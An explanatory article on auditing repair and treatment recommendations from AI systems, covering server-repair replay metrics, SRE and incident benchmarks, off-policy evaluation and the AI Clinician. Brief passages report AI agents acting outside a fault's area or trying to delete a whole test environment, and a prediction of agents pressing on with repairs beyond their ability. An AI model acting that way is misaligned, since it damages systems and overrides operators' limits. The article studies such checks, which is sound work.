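# Auditing corrective actions recommended by AI systems

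## What it means to audit a recommended fix

A corrective action is a step meant to remove a fault or its effects, such as rebooting a computer, replacing a part, patching a program, or changing a patient's treatment. AI systems now recommend such steps. Auditing these recommendations means checking whether they are appropriate, both individually and across the many cases a system handles.

When a server in a data center fails a stress test, an AI system can recommend what to do next. The test runs heavy workloads on the machine for many hours, then reports whether it is healthy, along with error messages, temperatures and measured bandwidths. The system uses these results to recommend a step such as rebooting the server, reseating a memory module (pulling it out and plugging it back in) or replacing the module. Technicians then run the test again, and if the server still fails, the system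 makes another recommendation. A repair episode covers everything from the first failure to the passed test. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind at Google, where each machine has over 100 replaceable parts, with several possible repairs for each, and a case goes to expert technicians after too many failed rounds.

AI systems recommend fixes in machine repair and other fields. Facebook (2020) described a model that learns from past fixes to predict which repair a failed server needs. In cloud operations, AI agents investigate incidents and sometimes resolve them. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an engineer asking the company's model why about 44 tests had stopped running. The model traced the problem to a software switch turned on that morning. Security teams are working through patches for flaws that AI models found. Forlini (2026) reported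 in *'A failure of implementation'* that a senator's office linked botched patches of this kind to some of the November 2026 outages. In medicine, decision-support software recommends a drug or dose to a clinician.

### Diagnosis and action

A diagnosis is a claim about what is broken, and an action is what someone does about it. The two are usually both right or both wrong, but one can be right while the other is wrong.

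The system can recommend the wrong action after a correct diagnosis, or the right action after a wrong one. Suppose the server fails because a memory module is loose in its slot. The system identifies the right module but recommends a reboot, which leaves the module loose. Now suppose the test timed out because a background program had used up the server's memory. The system blames a different program and recommends a reboot, which clears both programs, and the server passes.

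Recommended fixes often go wrong because a symptom looks like a cause. Wen and colleagues describe servers that reported both memory errors and slow traffic on PCIe, the link between the processor and attached devices. The failing memory was slowing the link, but Google's older rules treated these as two faults and called for two repairs. Repairing the link first required another round of testing, and repairing both meant replacing sound parts. Language models also have difficulty telling symptoms from causes. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates the company's model as superhuman at reading logs but still weak at separating causation from correlation.

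In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) scored diagnosis and repair separately. They planted faults in running cloud software, asked AI agents for a written diagnosis and then a repair, and checked the state of the system to see whether the repair had worked. Depending on the agent and its underlying model, 38.1% to 72.6% of diagnoses were right and 40.4% to 78.5% of repairs worked. Since no agent diagnosed more than 72.6% of the failures correctly, the agent that repaired 78.5% must have repaired some it had misdiagnosed. The gap is only about six points, though, and grading errors could account for part of it, because a language model graded the diagnoses and agreed with a human expert on 95% of a sample of 100.

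The opposite gap, between locating a fault and repairing it, can be much wider. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a live system in which about sixty faults arrived within an hour, several at once. The agents often located a fault but almost never finished repairing it while it was still active, and the best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100 for the whole path from alert to repair. Time pressure explains some of this, because each fault lasted four to twelve minutes and the agents got a turn every two minutes. Tian and colleagues deliberately made the hour harsher than a normal one.

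The terms used in practice can obscure whether the diagnosis or the repair was wrong. Facebook called a repair ticket "misdiagnosed" when the suggested repair did not work, although a repair can also fail after a correct diagnosis. An auditor who has only that label cannot tell whether to improve the diagnosis or the choice of repair.

### Four questions about an action

A recommended action is appropriate if it addresses the real fault, is likely to work, is no larger or harder to undo than needed, and leaves everything else working.

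A server can pass its test with the fault still in it. If a reboot clears the errors from a memory module that is slowly failing, the machine returns to service and fails again a week later. Clark and colleagues created a similar problem in software. They set the services of a hotel-booking application to give up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times, sent it heavy traffic, and added a brief burst of processor load. Every request timed out, all the retries arrived together, and the overload sustained itself after the burst ended. Restarting the services might clear the overload, but the retry settings would remain, so another burst could cause it again.

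Judging whether an action is likely to work means comparing it with doing nothing, because some faults pass on their own. *Making life better one large system at a time* (Goldszmidt, 2012) lists the four repairs available to Autopilot, Microsoft's system for managing its data centers: Reboot, ReImage, Replace and DoNothing. DoNothing belongs on the list as the baseline for the other three. If 80% of servers with a certain error would pass their next test untouched, a reseat after which 80% pass has achieved nothing.

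Repair plans commonly start with small actions. Google's plan for a suspect processor is to reseat it, then swap it, and only then swap the motherboard. Facebook sometimes preferred to try a reboot or a firmware upgrade first, because these take less time and nobody has to touch the hardware. But a small step that fails adds another round of testing, so the smallest action is not always the best one. Let *p* be the chance that a reboot cures the server, *r* the hours for a reboot and the test after it, and *s* the hours for a swap and its test, and assume that the swap is sure to work. Rebooting first takes *r* + (1 − *p*)*s* hours on average, compared with *s* hours for swapping at once, so it saves time when *p* > *r*/*s*. With an eight-hour test and a sixteen-hour wait for a technician, *r* is 8 and *s* is 24, and the reboot is worth trying if it works in more than one case in three. The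 price of the module and the risk of damage during the swap make a reboot worth trying at even lower odds. Facebook similarly gave each repair its own confidence threshold, based on the benefits of right predictions and the losses from wrong ones.

The remaining question is whether the fix harmed the rest of the system. A technician who swaps a module can knock loose the cable beside it, and a patch that closes one hole in a program can stop another function from working. Engineers call this a regression, which means that something that worked before the fix fails after it. Tian and colleagues measured part of this danger by calculating the share of an agent's actions that reached outside the area affected by the fault or broke an explicit safety rule, for instance by trying to delete the whole test environment. Because an action within the affected area can still do harm, they also measured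 how many users' requests failed or ran slowly during the entire run.

### One outcome per case

If the technician swaps the module and the server passes, nobody can observe whether a reseat would have worked as well. The auditor's position is worse if the AI system recommended the reseat and the technician overruled it, because the only result is for the swap, not for the recommended fix.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem in a benchmark because they can rerun the same faults, which operators can't do in a data center. Tian and colleagues ran the same schedule of faults with the agent and with nobody intervening, and compared the damage to users. They also credited a repair only if the agent completed it before the fault's scheduled end, so that no agent earned points for a fault that went away by itself.

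It does offer a repair record, the stored history of what people observed, what they did and what happened next. Autopilot, for example, kept a log of sensor reports, machine states and repair actions. The difficulty is that earlier decision-makers did not choose those actions at random. They followed a policy, a rule, human or machine, that maps the facts of a case to an action. Under Autopilot's policy, the repair depended on the reported error and the machine's recent repair history. "Reboot after a first failure, swap the module after a second" is also a policy.

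Suppose technicians applied that last rule to 100 servers. Seventy passed after the reboot. The other 30 got new memory modules, and 27 of those passed. The recorded success rate is 90% for swaps and 70% for reboots, but technicians swapped modules only in servers that a reboot had failed to fix. An auditor who compared only the two rates might approve a system that swaps modules at the first failure, which would put new memory in the 70 servers that needed only a reboot.

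An auditor can reason about this using propensity, the probability that the past decision-makers would have taken a given action in a given case. Under the rule above, a reboot has a propensity of 1 for a server failing for the first time, and every other action has a propensity of 0. Nobody reseated a module at any stage, so the record contains no evidence on how many of the 27 servers needed only that. A reseat is outside the record's support, which is the set of actions that people took often enough in similar cases for an auditor to learn from the results. Real technicians follow their rules less strictly, and their departures from routine make comparisons possible.

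Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. Label noise means errors in the recorded outcome of a case or in the recorded right answer. For example, a technician might reseat three memory modules at once, and when the server passes its test, all three reseats are recorded as successes although only one module was loose. Another technician might log a swap that never took place. Intermittent faults cause errors too. *Hardware remediation at scale*, a paper on Facebook's repair system, describes transient hardware problems that are more frequent under heavy load. A server with such a problem may pass a lighter test and be recorded as repaired.

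Even accurate records become outdated when the cases a system handles start to differ from the cases behind the records. This change is called distribution shift, and in a data center it happens with every new generation of servers. After six months of work on a new platform, Wen and colleagues had found only half as many distinct kinds of failure as they knew from earlier platforms. The change can also be trivial. One update added a prefix to the name of a familiar error message, and a program that matched names exactly would have mistaken the old fault for a new one.

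### Before deployment, before each action and after it

Auditors can check recommendations at three moments, and different errors come to light at each.

Before deployment, operators decide whether the system should advise anyone at all. They can test it on past repair episodes, a benchmark, or a small share of live cases. These tests reveal recurring errors, such as recommending swaps for servers that need a reboot, but not mistakes about a kind of fault that first appears a year later.

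A check before each action covers one recommendation for one server. The reviewer needs to establish whether the proposed swap fits the symptoms, whether someone has cut the power before a technician pulls a high-voltage part, and whether enough servers will stay in service during the repair. Wen and colleagues mention damage from pulling such a part with the power on as a reason to keep a system from recommending repairs that technicians never make. To keep enough servers in service, Facebook could limit how many machines were under repair at once. Software can enforce some of these conditions. Tian and colleagues, for example, placed a layer between agent and system that checked the target of every change and capped the number of changes per turn. Judging whether the swap is a sensible remedy for a particular server usually takes a person, and people have time to review only some of the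 cases.

After the action, technicians repeat the stress test, but passing once is weak evidence that the repair worked. Tian and colleagues counted a fault as repaired only when its symptom disappeared and did not return. Applying that standard to the server means watching it, and the machines that depend on it, for some time after it returns to work. *Hardware remediation at scale* describes using a set of thresholds to monitor how well repairs worked over time across a whole fleet, which can reveal a slow decline that no single ticket would show.

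The check after an action must also determine when the system should stop trying. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts an outage in which AI agents attempt a repair beyond their ability, make matters worse and keep going. The people who step in then have to deal with the original fault and everything the agents have changed. He has no actual case to cite, but the remedy is easy to implement, and Google's limit on the number of failed rounds is one form of it. The results of each round also go into the repair record, so a server that passes by luck today adds label noise to the next audit.

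## Comparing recommendations with past repairs

An auditor can test a recommendation system without touching a server by replaying recorded cases that technicians have already solved. In a replay, the auditor gives the system the test results that the technicians had and compares its suggestions with what they did. The main score is the replication rate, the share of past cases in which the system also recommends the action that preceded recovery.

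### Replaying an episode

Wen and colleagues replayed 941 recent episodes from Google's data centers. In an episode with *n* failed tests, technicians carried out a set of actions after each failure, and these sets are labeled *A*₁, *A*₂, …, *A*ₙ. Swapping memory module 3 and swapping memory module 4 count as different actions. Nobody knows which of the earlier actions helped, but the server passed right after *A*ₙ, so the replay treats the actions in *A*ₙ as probably useful.

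The system can't repair an old server from start to finish, because the record has no results for repairs that nobody tried. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the system separately on each failed test in the record, which gave them a set of suggestions for each one: *S*₁, *S*₂, …, *S*ₙ. They pooled these suggestions and looked for the final actions among them:

*R* = 1 if *A*ₙ ⊆ *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂ ∪ … ∪ *S*ₙ, and *R* = 0 otherwise

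Here ∪ combines sets, and ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. An episode therefore counts as replicated only if the system suggested each final action at one or more of the tests. The replication rate is the average of *R* over all episodes.

Technicians often do several things in the last round, and perhaps only one of them was necessary. An action-weighted version of the rate gives partial credit, by dividing the number of final actions that the system suggested by the number of all final actions:

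*W* = |*A*ₙ ∩ (*S*₁ ∪ *S*₂ ∪ … ∪ *S*ₙ)| / |*A*ₙ|

For replicated episodes there is also an estimated number of iterations, meaning how many rounds pass before the system has suggested all the final actions:

*K* = the smallest *k* for which *A*ₙ ⊆ *S*₁ ∪ … ∪ *S*ₖ

The difference *K* − *n* is then an estimate of the rounds saved.

In a hypothetical case, a server fails with memory errors and a slow PCIe link. The technicians reboot it, then reseat memory module 3, then swap that module and replace the PCIe cable in the same round, after which the server passes. Two AI systems receive the results of the same three failed tests.

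| Failed test | Technicians | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reboot | Reseat module 3 | Swap module 3 |
| 2 | Reseat module 3 | Swap module 3, replace cable | Swap module 3 |
| 3 | Swap module 3, replace cable | Swap module 3, replace cable | Swap module 3 |

System A has suggested both final actions by the second test, so *R* = 1, *W* = 1 and *K* = 2, which is one round fewer than the technicians needed. System B never suggests the cable, so it has *R* = 0, *W* = 1/2 and no *K*.

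Now suppose only the module was faulty and its errors were slowing the link, as happened in some of Google's servers. System B was then right at the first test and would have saved two rounds and a cable. System A still scores better on every measure, because it recommended replacing the same working part that the technicians replaced.

### Reading the results

HardwareDx, the system that Wen and colleagues built, replicated the final actions in 63.42% of the episodes, compared with 56.23% for Google's existing automated system. The action-weighted rates were 73.04% and 62.50%. In the replicated episodes, HardwareDx reached the final actions an average of 0.50 rounds earlier than the technicians, and the existing system reached them 0.29 rounds earlier.

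The lead of about 7 percentage points in the replication rate is probably not due to chance. The figures have no error margins, but if the two rates were independent, a sample of 941 would give their difference a standard error of about 2.3 points. It is harder to tell what the rates measure.

The results don't apply to the whole fleet. The sample was deliberately more varied and more difficult than the cases technicians normally meet, with cases chosen by symptom and by the number of rounds the repair had taken. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it can change the size of one system's lead over another. Suppose that hard cases make up half of a sample and a tenth of the fleet. An old system replicates 40% of the hard cases and 80% of the easy ones, and a new system replicates 60% and 78%. The new system leads by 69% to 60% in the sample, but only by 76.2% to 76% in the fleet.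 An auditor who knows how common each kind of case is in the fleet can correct for this by weighting the results.

The number of suggestions matters even more. A system that recommended every possible action at every test would have a replication rate and a weighted rate of 100%, and it would need only one round in every episode, the best possible result. Its advice would be useless, since technicians would have to reseat and swap everything in the machine. HardwareDx can't do this because it proposes at most one action per part at each test, but a system with the same restriction could still reseat every part after the first failure and swap every part after the second.

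An auditor should therefore read the replication rate together with the average number of different actions the system proposed per episode, and compare that average with the number the technicians carried out. In the example above, the technicians took four different actions, System A proposed three and System B proposed one. Wen and colleagues don't report these counts, so part of HardwareDx's lead could come from proposing more repairs than the existing system.

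The figures for rounds saved need similar care. *K* can never be larger than *n*, so the measure can never show a system to be slower than the technicians. Each average excludes episodes in which the system missed a final action, and its advice may have wasted the most time in those episodes. The two averages also cover different episodes, because the two systems replicated different ones.

The technicians' failed repairs also give the system information it wouldn't have on its own. HardwareDx's inputs include the repairs already tried, so from the second failed test onward they show what the technicians did and that it didn't work. System A in the example never suggested a reboot, but by the second test it could rule one out.

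### Checking a single recommendation

A replication rate describes performance over many cases, but before a technician acts on one recommendation, an auditor would like to know whether people have taken the same action in similar cases and how it turned out. Wen and colleagues built such a check into the method HardwareDx used in the replay.

For each part and each possible action, the method relies on estimates of the action's propensity and of the chance that the server passes its next test if technicians take that action. The model learned both from about 264,000 past episodes on six types of machine. It learned propensities from everything technicians did or left undone, but it could learn the chance of success only from the options they chose, because the others have no recorded result.

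Suppose the estimates for memory module 3 look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Option | Propensity | Chance of passing the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0.348 | 0.15 |
| Reseat it | 0.400 | 0.35 |
| Swap it | 0.250 | 0.70 |
| Clean its contacts | 0.002 | 0.90 |

The system first applies the no-action gate. If the server is likely enough to pass without changes to the module, the system recommends no action on it, which avoids replacing hardware because of a temporary software fault. With the gate at 0.5, a 0.15 chance of passing is too low, so the system goes on to consider repairs.

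The system then discards every action whose propensity is below a threshold, say 0.01. This rules out cleaning the contacts, although it has the highest estimated chance of success. Technicians would have done it only about twice in 1,000 similar cases, so the estimate of 0.90 is close to a guess, and one wrongly logged repair could have produced it. Choosing the highest estimate increases the risk of error, because the highest estimate is often the one with the largest error. From the remaining actions, which have support in the record, the system picks the one with the best chance of success, in this case the swap.

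Written out for a part *c*, with *a* for an action and *t* for the two thresholds:

- If *P*(pass | leave *c* alone) ≥ *t*₁, recommend no action.
- Otherwise keep the actions for which propensity(*c*, *a*) ≥ *t*₂.
- Among these, recommend the action with the highest *P*(pass | *a* on *c*), or no action if none remain.

The threshold determines how far the system can depart from past practice. At 0.01, the system recommends the swap. At 0.3, only the reseat would meet the threshold, and the system would recommend it even though its estimate for the swap is twice as high. At zero, the system would send a technician to clean contacts based on two cases in a thousand. Wen and colleagues do not give the values they used, so an auditor of such a system should ask for them and test how changing them affects the recommendations.

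Two features of the method could mislead an auditor. The estimate for leaving a part alone includes cases where technicians repaired other parts of the machine in the same round. A sound module can therefore have a high estimate because technicians repaired something else, so the figure doesn't show how often servers recover without any repair. The fallback, "no action", is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the part looks healthy or that it needs a repair but no repair has enough precedent. The log should record these cases separately, because a person ought to review the second kind.

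The method depends on the two estimates being accurate. Wen and colleagues compared predicted rates with observed ones on one type of machine and found an average gap of 0.15 percentage points. That is very small, but technicians do nothing to most parts in most tests, which is easy for a model to predict. The average could therefore hide much larger errors for uncommon repairs, where the propensity threshold matters most.

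Google has tested this method only in replay. In the live trial on production machines, HardwareDx instead predicted which parts were faulty, and the system then took the next step in a fixed repair plan for each one.

### Earlier uses of repair records

Facebook was recommending repairs from past cases years before HardwareDx. In 2018, *Hardware remediation at scale* described a system that used natural language processing (software that works on written text) to recommend repair actions. *Predicting Remediations for Hardware Failures in Large-Scale Datacenters* (Lin, Davoli and colleagues, 2020) described a model that, according to its abstract, predicted the repair for an undiagnosed failure from similar tickets that technicians had closed. Facebook wanted the model for the period after new hardware or software arrives, when engineers have not yet written rules for the new failures.

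By 2021 the company, now called Meta, had replaced a fixed sequence of repair steps with a platform called RepairBrain. Meta (2021) says that operators can write rules that tie a failure to an action, or a model can predict which action is most likely to fix the problem. That prediction resembles the last step of HardwareDx's method, but Meta's description does not mention a minimum propensity or anything else that would stop the model from favoring an action that technicians had rarely tried.

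The same approach works outside data centers wherever people log their corrections. The European Central Bank maintains a database of bonds, shares and other securities, and staff at the national central banks correct errors in it. Every correction leaves an entry showing the data before and after. *Introducing explainable supervised machine learning into interactive feedback loops* (Mougan, Kanellos and colleagues, 2022) used over a million of these changes to predict which records a data manager would correct. It trained models on the oldest 60% of the entries and kept the newest 20% for the final test, so that no model could learn from corrections made after the ones it had to predict.

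The choice of past cases can change the results of a test like this. Most of the logged changes came from a tool for correcting many values at once, while managers did their ordinary checking in a different tool. On the full test data, somebody had changed 96.3% of the issue dates that the model flagged, and the model found 66.7% of all the changed issue dates. On the corrections from the ordinary checking tool, it flagged no issue dates. For a security's status, the share of changed records that the model found fell only from 80.1% to 74.6%. An auditor who looked only at the full log would have approved a model that was useless for issue dates in the tool where managers were going to use it.

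A mass repair campaign in data centers could have the same effect. If technicians once replaced the same cable in thousands of servers, a system could get a high replication rate by recommending that cable and still be poor at recommending other repairs.

### Comparing fixes written in words

Replay is straightforward when actions come from a fixed list. But a language model asked how to end a cloud outage describes a fix in its own words, which differ from those of the engineers who ended the outage. A person or program then has to decide whether the two descriptions refer to the same fix.

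*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collects 950 incident reports that Atlassian, GitHub, Google Cloud, Google Workspace and Microsoft Azure published after outages. Of these, 832 include the mitigation, meaning the steps that ended the outage. Eight language models had to write the cause and mitigation of each incident from its title and a short summary. Programs compared their answers with the published text. One measure, BLEU-4, counts shared sequences of one to four words. Another, BERTScore, uses an older language model to compare meanings, so a paraphrase can still score well.

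The models appear to fail completely when judged by BLEU-4 alone, but to do rather well when judged by BERTScore alone. On a scale of 0 to 100, no model's first-choice mitigations averaged more than 0.86 on BLEU-4 for any of the five providers, while the BERTScores for the same answers ranged from about 71 to 80.

Tran and colleagues therefore also checked answers by hand. They drew 25 incidents at random from each provider and compared 375 mitigations from three models with the published ones. Of these, 97 (25.87%) were correct: 8 matched the published fix precisely, 82 were right in substance but lacked details, and 7 contained factual errors. Of the 278 wrong answers, 177 were wrong because of invented facts.

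The hand check also shows that a similarity score can rank models wrongly. GPT-4.1 got 49 of its 125 mitigations right, Qwen3-32B got 28, and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 got 20. Their BERTScores, averaged over the five providers, were 77.8, 78.0 and 76.0, so an auditor choosing by BERTScore would have preferred Qwen3-32B to GPT-4.1. METEOR, which matches single words and their synonyms, put the three models in the right order for every provider, though with only three models that could be luck.

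A useless recommendation can score well, as one incident shows. In July 2022, Google's customers could not attach files to support cases. Engineers switched off the attachment feature and rolled back a change to a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The model recommended finding the root cause, implementing a fix, keeping users informed and holding a review afterward. This advice would fit almost any outage and gives an engineer no specific action to take, but it scored well because it shared the topic and stock phrases of the real report.

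Showing a model similar past incidents raises its scores but may not improve the fixes it recommends. When Tran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the five most similar earlier incidents along with each new one, its BERTScore for mitigations rose by two to three points for Azure, Google Cloud and GitHub. Each provider writes its reports in a recognizable style, so the model may have found better remedies or may only have learned how that provider phrases them. The published hand check doesn't show which, because it covers only answers the models gave without past incidents.

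Tests on published reports may also leak the answer, because engineers wrote the reports after the outage was over. A summary may mention the rollback that the model is supposed to propose. Two annotators independently edited each report to keep only what people knew when the incident began, removing sentences that revealed the cause or the fix. They then settled their disagreements by discussion. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, their agreement was about 0.9 for Azure and the two Google services but only about 0.63 for GitHub and Atlassian. Leaked answers are most likely to remain in the GitHub and Atlassian reports, which make up 573 of the 950.

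This cleaning doesn't help if the original report was in the model's training data. Tran and colleagues argue that memory is unlikely to explain the results because the scores were low, though they can't rule it out. A stronger precaution is to test only on incidents that happened after the model's training data ended. For servers, a replay should likewise exclude any episode the model learned from.

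The figure of 25.87% doesn't describe the best models available now. Tran and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5.2, and the three models they checked by hand are older than that. The models also worked from a short summary, while an engineer or an agent in a real outage can read logs and try things out.

### Where agreement is a poor guide

Of the 100 servers in the earlier example, 70 passed after a reboot and 27 after a memory swap, so a replay would cover 97 finished episodes. A system that copied the technicians would replicate all 97 without improving on any of them. A system that recommended the same reboot, then reseating the memory instead of swapping it, would have a replication rate of 70 out of 97, or 72%. If 20 of the 27 modules were only loose, reseating them would have fixed 20 servers without new parts, but the replay would still count all 27 as misses. It would also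 leave out the three servers that never passed, where better advice was most needed.

A high replication rate is therefore better evidence that a system is reasonable than that it is an improvement. The comparison with Google's existing system has the same weakness. The replay tested HardwareDx on technicians' past actions, the same kind of data it had learned its estimates from, which may have favored it. But technicians often worked from the existing system's advice, which should have made their actions resemble that advice and given that system an advantage. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

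The problem gets worse after deployment. Once technicians follow the system's recommendations, more of the repair record consists of the system's own choices, and the next replay largely compares the system with itself. Meta explains, for example, that RepairBrain's decision engines continually learn from past actions. The replication rate could then rise from year to year even if repairs took as long as before or longer. An auditor can limit this by having the log show what the system recommended, what the technician did, and whether the technician had chosen the action before seeing the recommendation.

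A case can have more than one right answer. Reseating a module and replacing it both fix a loose connection, and engineers can often end an outage by either rolling back a change or rerouting traffic. Tran and colleagues compared each answer with the one published fix, so they counted any other fix as wrong, even if it would have worked. Some of the 278 answers marked wrong may have been workable. But most of the correct answers lacked the detail an engineer would need to carry them out, so the 25.87% accuracy isn't obviously too low.

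A new fault has no past repair to compare a recommendation with. The propensity threshold doesn't help, because it discards every action without precedent, including the right one. Such faults are common on new hardware. Wen and colleagues had 111,764 past episodes for one of Google's established AI processors and only 1,381 for a newer one. Facebook's model was meant for the period when hardware is new, but technicians still had to fix a new kind of failure a few times without its help before there were any closed tickets to learn from.

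## Estimating the results of actions that were not taken

A replay shows how often a system agrees with technicians, but the system can improve on their decisions only where it disagrees with them. Off-policy evaluation addresses those cases by using records made under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do.

Suppose a data center has logged 1,000 repairs of servers with the same memory error. Technicians reseated the memory module in 200 of them, and 120 of those servers passed their next test. They replaced the module in the other 800, and 400 passed. Under the old policy, then, 520 of the 1,000 servers (52%) passed. An AI system now recommends always reseating the module, and the auditor wants to know how many of the 1,000 would have passed if technicians had done that.

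### Weighting past cases

Inverse propensity weighting uses only the cases in which technicians did what the new policy recommends. It counts each case several times so that it also represents similar cases in which technicians did something else. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) traces the method to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson. Online advertising poses the same problem, because a company learns only whether a user clicked on the advertisement it showed.

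The estimated success rate of the new policy is

*V* = (1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ *y*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = *π*(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / *p*(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

For each of the *n* cases, *x* is the set of recorded facts, *a* is the action taken, and *y* is 1 if the server passed and 0 if it failed. The propensity of the action is *p*, and *π* is the probability that the new policy would take that action. In the example, a reseat has a propensity of 200/1,000, or 0.2. The new policy always reseats, so each reseat gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each swap a weight of 0. The estimate is 120 × 5 / 1,000, or 60%, which looks like a gain of 8 percentage points over the old policy.

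This estimate is right on average if the propensities are correct, if technicians sometimes took the recommended action in every kind of case, and if the record contains every fact that influenced both their choice and the outcome.

Chance can still throw the figure off. Suppose technicians do reseat a fifth of modules in the long run, but in this batch of 1,000 they reseated 220, with 132 successes. The success rate of a reseat is still 60%, yet the formula gives 132 × 5 / 1,000, or 66%. The self-normalized form corrects this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases:

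*V* = Σ *w*ᵢ *y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

That gives 660/1,100, or 60% again. This form relies on the same assumptions. It is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as the record grows. The result cannot exceed 100%.

The doubly robust estimator adds a model that predicts the chance of success, *m*(*x*, *a*), for each action:

*V* = (1/*n*) Σ [ *m*(*x*ᵢ, *π*) + *w*ᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *m*(*x*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)) ]

Here *m*(*x*, *π*) is the predicted success of the action the new policy would take in that case. The second term corrects this prediction using the cases in which technicians took that action. Suppose the model predicts that 70% of reseats succeed. That would be 140 successes in the 200 reseats, but only 120 occurred. With a weight of 5, the shortfall of 20 subtracts 100 successes from the predicted 700, and the estimate falls from 70% to 60%.

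The estimator needs only one of its two parts to be accurate, so it also works when the model is right and the propensity is wrong. If an auditor mistakenly used a propensity of 0.1, each reseat would have a weight of 10 and simple weighting would give an impossible 120%. A model that correctly predicted 60% would need no correction, so the doubly robust estimate would stay at 60%.

Getting either part right can be hard. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) notes that perfect propensities are rare even in web search and advertising, where software makes the choices. Technicians and doctors don't publish the probabilities of their decisions, so an auditor has to estimate those probabilities from the actions they took.

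### A fact missing from the record

Now suppose that technicians reseated only modules that looked loose, that nobody recorded how a module looked, and that reseating a tight module would have worked 10% of the time. Always reseating would then have fixed 120 of the 200 servers with loose modules and 80 of the other 800, a true success rate of 20%. An auditor who trusted the estimate of 60% would have replaced a policy that works in 52% of cases with one that works in 20%.

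The looseness of the module is a hidden confounder, a fact that affected both the choice of action and its result but is missing from the record. The estimate used each reseat to represent itself and four swaps, but the modules in those four servers were tight. A doubly robust estimate would be just as wrong, because its propensities and predictions both come from the recorded facts. With a longer record of 100,000 repairs, the estimate would still be 60%, with a smaller margin of error.

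If technicians had ticked a box for loose modules, the auditor would have seen the problem. The propensity of a reseat would be 1 for a loose module and 0 for a tight one, so reseating a tight module would be outside the record's support. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) notes that weighting can't fill such a gap. The auditor could only give a range for the success rate of always reseating. Reseating fixed 120 servers and might have fixed anywhere from none to all of the 800 that weren't reseated, so the rate lies between 12% and 92%. This range contains the true figure but is too wide to justify the new policy.

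The estimate would be more accurate if technicians sometimes departed from routine. Suppose they had also reseated 40 of the 800 tight modules, and 4 of those servers passed. Each loose module would have a weight of 1, and each of the 40 tight ones would have a weight of 800/40 = 20. The estimate would be (120 × 1 + 4 × 20) / 1,000, or 20%, which is correct.

### Judging the estimate

That correct estimate depends heavily on 40 unusual repairs. If one more of them had succeeded by luck, the result would have risen by 2 percentage points. The effective sample size expresses this dependence as a number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

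*n*ₑ = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

With 200 weights of 1 and 40 weights of 20, the effective sample size is 1,000² / 16,200, or about 62. An estimate from a log of 1,000 repairs is therefore about as precise as one from 62 direct trials of the new policy. In the original example, with 200 weights of 5, the effective sample size was 200. The misleading estimate scored higher because effective sample size measures random error and doesn't account for bias from a hidden confounder.

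An auditor should ask for several diagnostics together:

- the effective sample size and the largest weights, especially for cases in which the new policy departs from the old one
- the share of recommendations with a very low propensity, which a propensity threshold like the one in HardwareDx's replay would have removed
- the average weight, which should be close to 1 (with the mistaken propensity of 0.1 it would have been 2)
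- estimates for policies whose quality is already known, such as the old policy and doing nothing
- results from several random divisions of the data into training and test cases, as in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, because a single division can favor one policy by luck

The auditor should also watch technicians at work and ask what they look at before choosing a repair. The auditor could not have learned from the log alone that they were checking for loose modules.

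Sensitivity analysis shows how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the result. Let *q* be the share of the 800 swapped servers that a reseat would have fixed. The success rate of always reseating is then 0.12 + 0.8*q*, which exceeds 52% only if *q* is above 50%. Reseating worked in 60% of the cases where technicians chose it, so always reseating loses its advantage if it would have worked just 10 points less often on the swapped servers. Anyone who has worked with the technicians would think a difference of that size likely.

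A more formal version assumes a limit on how much a hidden fact could have changed the odds of an action. The recorded odds of a reseat were 1 to 4. Suppose the odds were really 1 to 5 for some servers, a propensity of one in six. Each failed reseat might then stand for six servers instead of five. The 80 failures would represent 480 servers and leave 520 successes, so the worst-case success rate is 52%, the same as under the old policy. A hidden fact that changed the odds by a factor of only 1.25 could cancel the gain. With a factor of 2, each successful reseat might stand for only three servers, and the worst-case rate would be 36%.

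*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) applied a version of this analysis to a series of treatment decisions for simulated patients. One estimator gave a policy a value of 0.532 assuming no hidden distortion, and worst-case values of 0.515 and 0.338 allowing for distortion by a factor of 2 and 4. A second estimator gave 0.386, 0.534 and 0.287 for the same three settings. The worst-case value can't rise when the analysis allows more distortion, so the increase from 0.386 to 0.534 must be estimation error. An auditor should therefore ask for error margins on the sensitivity analysis too.

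### The AI Clinician

The best-known example of these problems comes from the treatment of sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the doses they give vary widely. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that recommends doses of both every four hours. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), the system sorts patients into 750 states and, for each state, picks the one of 25 dose combinations that it estimates will prevent the most deaths.

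AI Clinician, a system that recommends sepsis treatment, was trained on intensive-care records from one American teaching hospital and tested on 79,073 admissions elsewhere. Its developers scored a death as −100 and survival as +100. They built 500 versions and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit. Using self-normalized weighting, they estimated a median value of 84.5 for the AI's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. A trade report, *'AI Clinician' can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, said the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time, although no patient had been treated on its advice.

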